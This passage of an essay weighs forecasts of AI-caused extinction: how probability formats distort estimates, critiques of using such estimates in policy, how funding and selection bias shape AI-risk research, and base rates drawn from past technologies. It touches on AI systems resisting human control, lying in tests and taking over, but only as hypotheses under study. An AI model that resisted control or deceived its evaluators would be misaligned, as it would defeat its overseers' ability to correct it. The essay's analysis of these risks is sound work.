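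Neither median is clearly the respondents' real opinion. Answering in percentages may make 1% feel like the smallest natural answer, while examples about lightning and presidents may suggest that the X in "1 in X" should be in the millions. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also advises against using the "1 in X" format to compare risks, because people can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. More generally, the Forecasting Research Institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but greatly overestimate its probability when asked to think about it.

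It isn't known whether experts' estimates of extinction would change as much. Experts have usually thought about the subject beforehand, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, found that wording affected the timeline forecasts on every forecasting question it included. Some versions asked for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%. Others asked for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, such as 25. The two versions are logically equivalent.

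Some forecasters give extinction from AI a very low probability. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, seven of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI (4.3%) were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* puts the 5th percentile of the remaining forecasts at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or roughly one in a million by 2100.

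Even one in a million is too high to end a longtermist argument. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, it amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives. The probability would have to be below 10⁻¹⁶ for the expected loss to be less than one life, and there is a good reason not to write a number like that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the calculation is sound*. The overall probability of a disaster X is

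P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle collider has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the physicists' figure.

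A forecaster who refuses to go below one in a million may therefore be reasoning well. But the possibility of a mistake doesn't justify any particular number, because the overall risk depends heavily on how dangerous the collider would be if the argument were flawed. Someone who put that conditional risk at 50% would get an overall risk of 0.05%, and would need some reason for the 50%.

We should therefore compare forecasts below 1% cautiously. One person's 0.1% and another's 0.001% may both mean "possible, but extremely unlikely", especially if neither person has tried to express that belief as odds. The format effect explains little of the gap between 0.1% and 25%, since someone who believes 25% can easily write "1 in 4".

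The survey results aren't evidence that longtermism inflates forecasts, because the respondents were college graduates, not committed longtermists, and their values presumably didn't change between the two surveys. But longtermism makes overestimating a small probability matter more. If someone reports 0.5% when they should report one in a million, a government that ignores every risk below 1% will act the same either way, but a longtermist who multiplies the figure by 10¹⁶ will overestimate the expected loss five-thousandfold.

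### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI altogether. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to use past cases, as insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for current technology. Another is to use a well-tested theory. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids partly by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which there is no comparable model.

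That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor note varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Most superforecasters gave less than 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, though the Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on near-term questions.

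They also argue that track records can't reveal who overestimates the probability of rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other also knows the true probabilities but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling from their scores that the first is better.

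This is too pessimistic, because researchers could restrict their questions to rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the results would be good evidence that the forecaster's numbers are too high. A test like this could expose a general habit of overestimating unlikely events, but it couldn't show that a particular estimate of extinction from AI is too high, since someone's accuracy about rare floods may differ from their accuracy about superintelligence.

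Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are inflated, for several reasons:

- People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce that belief.
- People who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.
- Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.
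- Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster should choose a figure near the top of their range.

The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% has an overall credence of 0.505%, the average of the two. They get their best expected score under the logarithmic rule by reporting that figure, which looks high only to someone who expected 0.1%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

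The other suggestions are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how large any of these effects are. They also set aside reasons why forecasters might *underestimate* the risk, because they find those reasons less persuasive and think that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of justifying their estimates. That is a reasonable moral premise, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

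The same premise supports much of their case against using the estimates in policy. They believe a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify a ban, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a ban would increase it. A government that allows development to continue is also acting on an uncertain judgment about the risk.

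Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can still be useful, both as a complement to scenario planning and as a way to hold people accountable for what they predict about AI progress. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but thinks policymakers should also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a probability.

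### Who gains from a high estimate?

The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that a high estimate of existential risk can weaken the case that reducing it is extremely valuable, so longtermists may have less motive to exaggerate the risk than they seem to. He notes that many published estimates are pessimistic. Besides Ord's one in six, the astronomer Martin Rees put the collapse of civilisation by 2100 at one in two, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for extinction. In comments published by Vanderbilt University, Thorstad called for an "avoidance of panic and exaggeration". But in *High risk, low reward* (2023), he asks what would follow if the figures were right, without arguing that they are wrong.

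In his simplest model, each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The higher the risk of extinction per century, the less future there is to lose in expectation. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected future is 4 centuries long, and with a risk of 0.1% it is 999 centuries long.

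Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The reduction is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv

The risk has cancelled out. For a 10% cut, the figures are:

| Risk per century | Rise in chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Value of the cut |
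|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 1,000v | 0.1v |

Under other assumptions, a high risk estimate can weaken the longtermist case for safety work. If someone lowers the risk by one percentage point, rather than by a fixed fraction, the benefit is 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. If later centuries are steadily more valuable, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. So a longtermist who expected the risk to stay constant and wanted to make safety work look valuable would do better to quote a low risk.

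This changes if the risk will fall later. Many longtermists believe that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will give way to lasting safety if people survive it. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the safe future after it is worth S. Thorstad shows that a cut in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × f × S

The second term usually matters most. It rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls, because people who face a high risk for many centuries will probably never reach safety. With a 10% cut and a later risk of 0.1% per century, the formula gives:

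| Risk per century now | Danger never ends | Danger lasts two centuries | Danger lasts ten centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1v | 2.0v | 1.7v |
| 10% | 0.1v | 9.0v | 3.9v |
| 20% | 0.1v | 16.0v | 2.8v |
| 40% | 0.1v | 24.0v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend and a long life will follow, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

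He doubts that the danger will end soon. Greater unity between nations might lead governments to give more priority to safety from global risks, but he thinks it could raise that priority by a factor of twenty at most, which isn't nearly enough. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century, and a colony on Mars would probably not stop a machine that had taken over the Earth.

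Thorstad leaves out the most important argument here, that advanced AI will itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. If so, the dangerous period might last only decades, and a higher estimate of AI risk would make safety work look more valuable. Longtermists who hold this view may have equally strong motives to exaggerate the present danger and how safe the world will be afterwards. Critics have paid much less attention to the forecast of later safety, although in the model, lowering the assumed later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% makes a cut in today's risk about ten times as valuable.

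Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that mistakes have also led longtermists to greatly overstate the value of reducing risk. If so, they may recommend too much spending even when their forecasts are accurate, because overstating the benefits is a different error from overstating p(doom).

The incentive to exaggerate is simplest for people who don't appeal to the distant future. If a catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves 160 million of them on average, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth saves 16 million. Most donors and politicians probably think about danger this way, so an organisation could raise more money by quoting a higher number, whatever its staff believe about future generations. Nobody has shown how often this happens. Researchers could look for it by comparing the estimates that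 staff of safety organisations give anonymously with those they give in public.

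## How do values decide which AI risks are studied?

A campaign group that wants people to worry about AI can pay for research on the dangers and leave other questions alone, without exaggerating any number. A company that wants its customers to feel safe can do the reverse. Every study might be careful and accurate, and readers could still come away with a distorted picture.

Researchers can legitimately choose a question because it matters. The early twentieth-century sociologist Max Weber distinguished *value judgments*, which are claims that something is good or bad, from *value relevance*, which is a topic's connection with something people care about. He wanted social scientists to keep value judgments out of their findings, but he thought they needed value relevance to choose a topic at all, because there are endlessly many facts and most are not worth studying. Someone who thinks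 extinction would be the worst possible event has a good reason to study whether AI could cause it, and someone who cares most about workers has an equally good reason to study unemployment.

The philosopher Helen Longino made a similar distinction in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). *Constitutive* values, such as accuracy, determine what counts as acceptable scientific practice. *Contextual* values come from the society in which scientists work, and they can determine what scientists study. Longino thought contextual values could also affect the background assumptions that connect data with a hypothesis. For instance, an AI system's lie in a test is evidence of how it would behave with real power only if the test resembles real situations closely enough. Researchers who all share such an assumption may never examine it, which is why Longino wanted scientists to face criticism from people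 with different assumptions.

### Eight searches against two

Suppose researchers want to know whether highly capable AI systems would resist human control, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely before any research. There are ten pieces of evidence for each answer, all equally strong, and a piece found by chance would double the odds of the answer it supports. Someone who had all twenty pieces would still put the probability of "yes" at 50%.

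In a hypothetical case, funders worried about losing control of AI pay for eight searches for evidence of resistance and two for evidence of obedience. Each search finds one piece. A reader who starts at 50% and takes each published finding to double the odds for its side multiplies the odds of resistance by 2⁸ and divides them by 2². That gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. A reader who also knows that every search on both sides succeeded stays at 50%, because the eight-to-two split reflects only what the funders paid for.

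Real searches sometimes fail, and researchers are less likely to publish the failures. Suppose a search for evidence of resistance has an 80% chance of succeeding if AI systems would resist control and a 50% chance if they wouldn't. Each success multiplies the odds that they would resist by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If four of eight searches succeed, someone who starts at 50% and reads only about the successes will move to 87%, while someone who also reads about the failures will move to 14%.

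The funders in these examples did not necessarily make a mistake. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, eight searches for danger may be the right number. But readers have to make the correction themselves, so they need to know how much searching was done. A test largely avoids this problem if its designers will publish the result either way, however worried its funder is.

### Who pays

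The largest funder of research on AI catastrophe is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria vaccines and campaigns for farm animals, so it isn't purely longtermist. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it chooses causes by their importance, how much they can benefit from more money, and how much other donors neglect them.

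Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Coefficient Giving's grants on potential risks from AI up to December 2021, though not all of that concerned existential risk. Its spending on AI safety has since grown quickly, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 giving across all causes at just over $1 billion, so AI safety made up roughly a third.

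The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares it with other donors. These are six of the largest:

| Funder | Source of money or role | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
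| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, technology investor | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may appear twice because funders give through one another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is also higher than Coefficient Giving's own. If the bulletin's figures are right, Coefficient Giving supplied about 75% of the total for these six in 2025 and will supply about 57% in 2026. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. It also omits government funding, such as the £100 million Britain announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

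Different donors fund different questions. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, off-switches and liability laws. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on an AI company's success, focuses its AI safety work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. All of these may be worth studying, but someone who read only the foundation's research would learn little about whether to slow AI down.

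### Paying for the forecasts

Donors with longtermist concerns have also paid for much of the evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Besides funding the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, and recommending many of its worried participants, Open Philanthropy has given the Forecasting Research Institute:

- $6.3 million over three years for the science of forecasting, partly to reduce existential risk (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*)
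- $10.1 million over three years, partly for research on how to forecast existential risks (Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025))
- $1.1 million over two years for a panel of AI experts, presumably the one now called LEAP (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*)

The donor's money does not seem to have bought alarming numbers. The institute gave half the places in the adversarial collaboration to sceptics, and it has publicised results that cast doubt on high estimates. The donor's values are easier to see in the choice of question. A donor who cared mainly about inequality might have paid the same forecasters to spend eight weeks forecasting wages.

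Forecasts also influence funding. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly because many experts, and its own head of AI grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner. It has also given $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. A donor can therefore decide to give more because of research it funded. This is reasonable if the measurements are accurate and the donor would spend less if AI progress slowed. It would be worrying if grantees looked less carefully for a slowdown because they expected to lose their jobs if there was one.

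### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Selection affects who studies AI as well as which topics they study. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, so experts would expect human-level AI too soon even if nothing in their training misled them.

Here is how that could work. Suppose everyone who studies AI carefully arrives at 2050 on average, but temperament makes half of them say 2040 and the other half 2060. If people with the earlier date are three times as likely to enter the field, the average forecast within it is

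0.75 × 2040 + 0.25 × 2060 = 2045

Although nobody in the field has changed their mind to suit their career, experts in a survey would still give a date five years earlier than equally well-informed outsiders would.

In a collection of public predictions, AI Impacts found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Other AI researchers expected it earlier than people outside the field, though those samples were small. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, so any bias among them would affect most published timelines. AI Impacts acknowledges that the experts may know more, and in the 2022 tournament, experts' forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad was closer than the superforecasters'.

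People who already fear a catastrophe may be more likely to study AI risk and to answer surveys about it. In a hypothetical example, a survey goes to 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 2%, for an average of 5.6%. If 40% of the more worried group and 10% of the others reply, there are 80 replies from each group, and the average reply is 11%.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction if people who think the subject is silly are eager to say so. Researchers can reduce it by leaving the topic out of the invitation and paying people to take part. They can check for it by comparing people who answer at once with those who answer only after several reminders.

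Neither precaution is easy to take in a forecasting tournament, because participants have to know the subject and work on it for weeks. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for volunteers for the 2022 tournament, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who joined such an unusual project were more open than most to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

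That is possible, but participants said they lost interest because everything took longer than they expected. A personality test would help settle the matter, as would the commenter's other suggestion, to recruit academics who work on unrelated subjects and are as busy as the experts. If these academics gave equally high estimates, an interest in existential risk could not explain the high estimates, although openness to strange ideas still could.

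### Concentration and specialisation

Cremer and Kemp object that a small, unrepresentative group has too much influence over a subject that concerns everyone. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Billionaires and millionaires fund a disproportionate share of it, and some also sit on advisory boards. Cremer and Kemp add that the field's ideas have spread beyond universities, reaching a British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General. They want a more diverse field and more democratic ways of judging the policies it proposes.

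The way Coefficient Giving now works partly supports their complaint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, describes how its staff not only choose among applications but also identify gaps in the field, find people to lead projects that would fill them, and help those people get started. A new staff member would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and in one case the organisation approved $10 million for an institute twelve days after the first conversation. Speed has obvious advantages if powerful AI is close, but a blind spot shared by those few people could leave a gap in the whole field.

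Values may also affect which remedies get attention. Cremer and Kemp noticed that existential risk researchers were often willing to consider stopping dangerous biological experiments but not AI research. This may be because bans are more feasible in biology, though they had seen no convincing argument that they are. They also suggested that the researchers wanted advanced AI because it was central to the future they hoped for. At least one major donor, Tallinn, is interested in speed limits and off-switches and now pays for work on restrictions.

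A good reply to part of the complaint is that communities may all do better by their own standards when each has the most influence over what it cares about most than if every field had to represent every moral view equally. Longtermists care about existential risk far more than most people do, while people with other values direct much larger sums to medicine, poverty and the environment.

This reply works better for research than for policy. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way of preventing catastrophes, and everyone would have to live under it, whatever they thought of longtermism. Defenders of specialisation can answer that governments listen to many other groups before doing anything so drastic. That is probably true of ordinary legislation, but less so of quick decisions in an emergency.

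Even in research, specialising by topic can leave one side of a question unfunded. Suppose longtermists pay for work on AI catastrophe and everyone else pays for work on malaria. People who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely would rather buy malaria nets than fund research to prove it, so most research on the topic will come from people who expect to find danger. Coefficient Giving's preference for neglected causes doesn't solve this, because a cause can be well funded while research supporting one of the possible answers gets hardly any money. A donor who wanted a better estimate could pay sceptics to make their best case, as Open Philanthropy did to some extent in the adversarial collaboration.

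### Commercial money and missing research

AI companies have a financial reason to look for reassuring evidence. Coefficient Giving argues that the rewards for making AI more capable are usually immediate and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. A company can win customers by showing that its system helps doctors spot tumours, but it gains much less by finding out whether doctors who rely on the system lose their own skill. Someone who reads many reports of AI's benefits should therefore take into account how hard people looked for those benefits, just as someone who reads many reports of its dangers should.

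However, the amounts that companies and charities spend are a poor measure of how much people have searched for evidence of safety or of danger, because either kind of spending can produce either kind of evidence. When a company shows that its system can do a week's work without help, it also gives people who fear rapid progress a reason to shorten their timelines. A charity that pays for a new method of controlling AI may produce evidence that the problem is easier than it looked.

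Some harms may interest neither kind of funder. Suppose AI eliminates most call-centre jobs in a poor country. A donor who ranks causes by their effect on human survival would give this low priority. An AI company would earn nothing by studying it, and the workers can't afford to commission research themselves. Funding for such questions has started to appear. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, with a budget of $10–30 million. That is at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year.

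Until someone does this research, there will be no published findings about the call-centre workers, whether the harm to them is large or small. A reader who finds no studies has therefore learned only about funding, and has no reason to change their estimate of the harm.

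## Is technological optimism a base rate or a value?

When direct evidence about AI is scarce, many people rely on the record of earlier technologies. Electricity and vaccines did far more good than harm, and humanity has survived everything it has invented, so perhaps AI will turn out well too. People call this outlook technological optimism, but the name covers three different claims:

- Past technologies have mostly brought net benefits, and people have contained their harms.
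- AI will follow the same pattern.
- Technological progress is worth serious risks.

Technological optimism can combine a historical claim that past technology did more good than harm, a forecast that AI will do the same, and a moral premise that the risk is worth taking. A historian could admire the industrial revolution and still expect AI to end in disaster. Someone else could share that expectation and want to build AI anyway, because they think a cautious, stagnant world isn't worth preserving.

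### How optimists combine the claims

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, makes a historical claim, a forecast and a value judgment, often close together. He cites 300 years of history to argue that technology raises wages, and declares, "We believe in risk, in leaps into the unknown." He moves from history to forecast in a single sentence when he writes that people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology". The word "always" extends the claim to AI without adding evidence about AI.

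He also predicts that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. A reader could accept the prediction without agreeing that the deaths are murder. Testing a new medicine before selling it also leads to some deaths, and few people call that murder.

The manifesto quotes the physicist David Deutsch: "We have a duty to be optimistic." Deutsch's reason is that the future is open and everyone is responsible for it. That is a good reason to work for a better future, but not to expect one, because an open future can also go badly.

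In January 2026, Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode about the essay. In its summary, the firm writes that technology "can be a force for growth, progress, and abundance". Most people who fear AI would agree, since "can" is much weaker than "will always".

Narayanan and Kapoor separate their claims more carefully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their main prediction is that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Electric power brought few productivity gains for nearly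 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also took slow change as their default.

Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sometimes combine a forecast with a value, as when "AI as Normal Technology" calls AI a tool that "we can and should remain in control of". But they don't share Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm for risk. They want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave, and policies that help society withstand accidents and misuse.

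Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A reader could therefore agree with their whole picture of gradual change and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because a median doesn't describe the worst tenth of outcomes. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers a question about how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "we're on track". That is a separate forecast and needs its own evidence.

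### From the record to AI

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom agrees with the optimists about much of the past. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls and no black one, and Bostrom calls the cumulative effect on people "overwhelmingly positive".

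He adds that the effect on animals is harder to assess, because modern factory farms mistreat so many of them. The claim that technology has brought net benefits therefore depends on values as well as history. An economist and an animal advocate could agree on every fact about the twentieth century and still disagree about whether its inventions did more good than harm.

It is easier to agree that humanity has survived. To turn this into a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a class of comparable past cases, we can use the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has happened k times in n cases, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next case as

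(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that, before the first one, every underlying rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. No technology has caused human extinction, so k is zero and the probability that the next one will is 1/(n + 2). That is about 1% after 100 technologies and about 0.1% after 1,000.

Nobody knows whether to count 100 or 1,000. The steam engine could be one technology or dozens, and an optimist could lower the risk simply by dividing history more finely. But anyone who divides the past more finely should divide AI in the same way. If AI counts as m technologies, the probability that at least one of them causes extinction is m/(n + m + 1):

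| Way of counting | Past cases | AI counts as | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Fine categories for the past only | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fine categories throughout | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Only inventions as important as AI | 10 | 1 | 8.3% |

How much reassurance the record of past inventions offers about AI depends mainly on how important AI is compared with them. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls AI possibly the most important thing our civilisation has ever created, at least on a par with electricity and microchips. If he is right, there are very few comparable cases, and the record of ordinary inventions is much less reassuring.

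The starting assumption also matters more when there are few cases. Laplace's rule gives the very first technology a 50% chance of causing extinction, which is absurdly high for a stone axe. If someone starts at 1% instead, as if they had already seen 98 safe technologies, their estimate only falls to 0.9% after ten more safe ones, so it comes almost entirely from where they started.

### Does AI belong in the class?

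A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. Past technologies are a good reference class for AI only if AI resembles them in the ways that kept them safe. Andreessen argues that it does, because AI is a computer program that people own and control. People who fear AI reply that no earlier technology could make plans or resist being switched off.

Andreessen also calls AI a "universal problem solver" and "our Philosopher's Stone". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers who talk this way treat AI less as a technology than as a magical substance that will dissolve the faults of human institutions. It is awkward to expect unprecedented benefits from AI while assuming its dangers will resemble those of earlier technologies. The two expectations don't contradict each other, since a program could be extremely capable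 and completely obedient, but anyone making this forecast has to show that AI will be both.

It also matters why earlier technologies turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American steamboat operators, meatpackers and garment manufacturers all neglected safety as they competed, while other people suffered the consequences, and that regulation can end such races by making companies bear the consequences themselves. They think markets help too. The self-driving car company Cruise, for instance, fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. If precautions like these explain the good record, it supports optimism about AI only if similar precautions continue. Andreessen lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. An optimist who wants to drop the precautions can't assume that the good record will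 continue.

### The survivors' record

Another problem with Laplace's rule is that nobody could survive human extinction to record it. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where each new technology has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where the chance is 5%. After 100 technologies, about 905 of the safe planets and 6 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Historians on all 911 planets will report that no technology has ever killed everyone.

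About 99% of the surviving planets are safe, so a historian who knows how the planets started out should be fairly confident that hers is safe, even though no historian could have reported anything but survival. People disagree about whether the same reasoning works for a single planet whose risk is unknown, and about how much comfort we should take from our own survival.

Near misses are more informative, because survivors can record them. Bostrom believes humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, and he cites an estimate, based on past close calls, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low. Counting nuclear weapons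 as one more safe technology ignores this disagreement.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is a forecast about the rest of the urn. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
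- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the physicist Leo Szilard didn't know that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

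Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis also contains a value judgment. He defines "devastation" as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global output lasting over a decade. He set this threshold below extinction because he thinks losses on that scale could outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, assumes that black balls exist but rejects constant state surveillance.

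### The rival base rate

The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration started from a different reference class, species that encountered a more capable species. Bostrom thinks the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of two archaic human populations, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans.

This base rate depends just as much on what we count. If we count only Neanderthals and Denisovans, there are two extinctions in two cases, and Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance for the next. If we add chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, which are still alive, there are two extinctions in six cases, and the chance falls to 37.5%. Adding rats and pigeons, which do well in our cities, would lower it further. The examples that come to mind are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember the species we wiped out and overlook those we hardly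 affected.

AI may not belong in this class either. People design AI, test it and decide whether to release it, and Neanderthals did none of this with *Homo sapiens*. Andreessen adds that AI has not spent billions of years evolving to compete for survival. Narayanan and Kapoor object that species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is power over the environment, which humans have gained mostly through technology. On their view, AI could increase human power instead of competing with it. But building AI doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control of it, so the fact that AI is an invention isn't enough to dismiss the comparison with other species.

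Neither base rate can settle the forecast, because the result depends on how the forecaster weights them. Weighting the technology class (1%) at 90% and the species class (37.5%) at 10% gives 4.65%, while weighting them equally gives 19.25%. The forecaster has to justify the weights with evidence about AI itself, such as how reliably people can control current systems and whether control becomes harder as the systems improve.

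### What evidence would change the view?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen asks people who fear extinction what would falsify their hypothesis. The question is fair, and optimists should have to answer it too. Their answer has to be something people could observe in time to act, so human extinction doesn't count.

Andreessen's own claim that more technology can solve every material problem does badly on this test. Whenever a problem persists, a believer can say that it needs more technology, so no failure counts against the claim. If no evidence would change someone's view, it works as a value that guides what they support, even if they express it as a forecast. They may simply be stubborn about a factual question, but more facts won't persuade them in either case.

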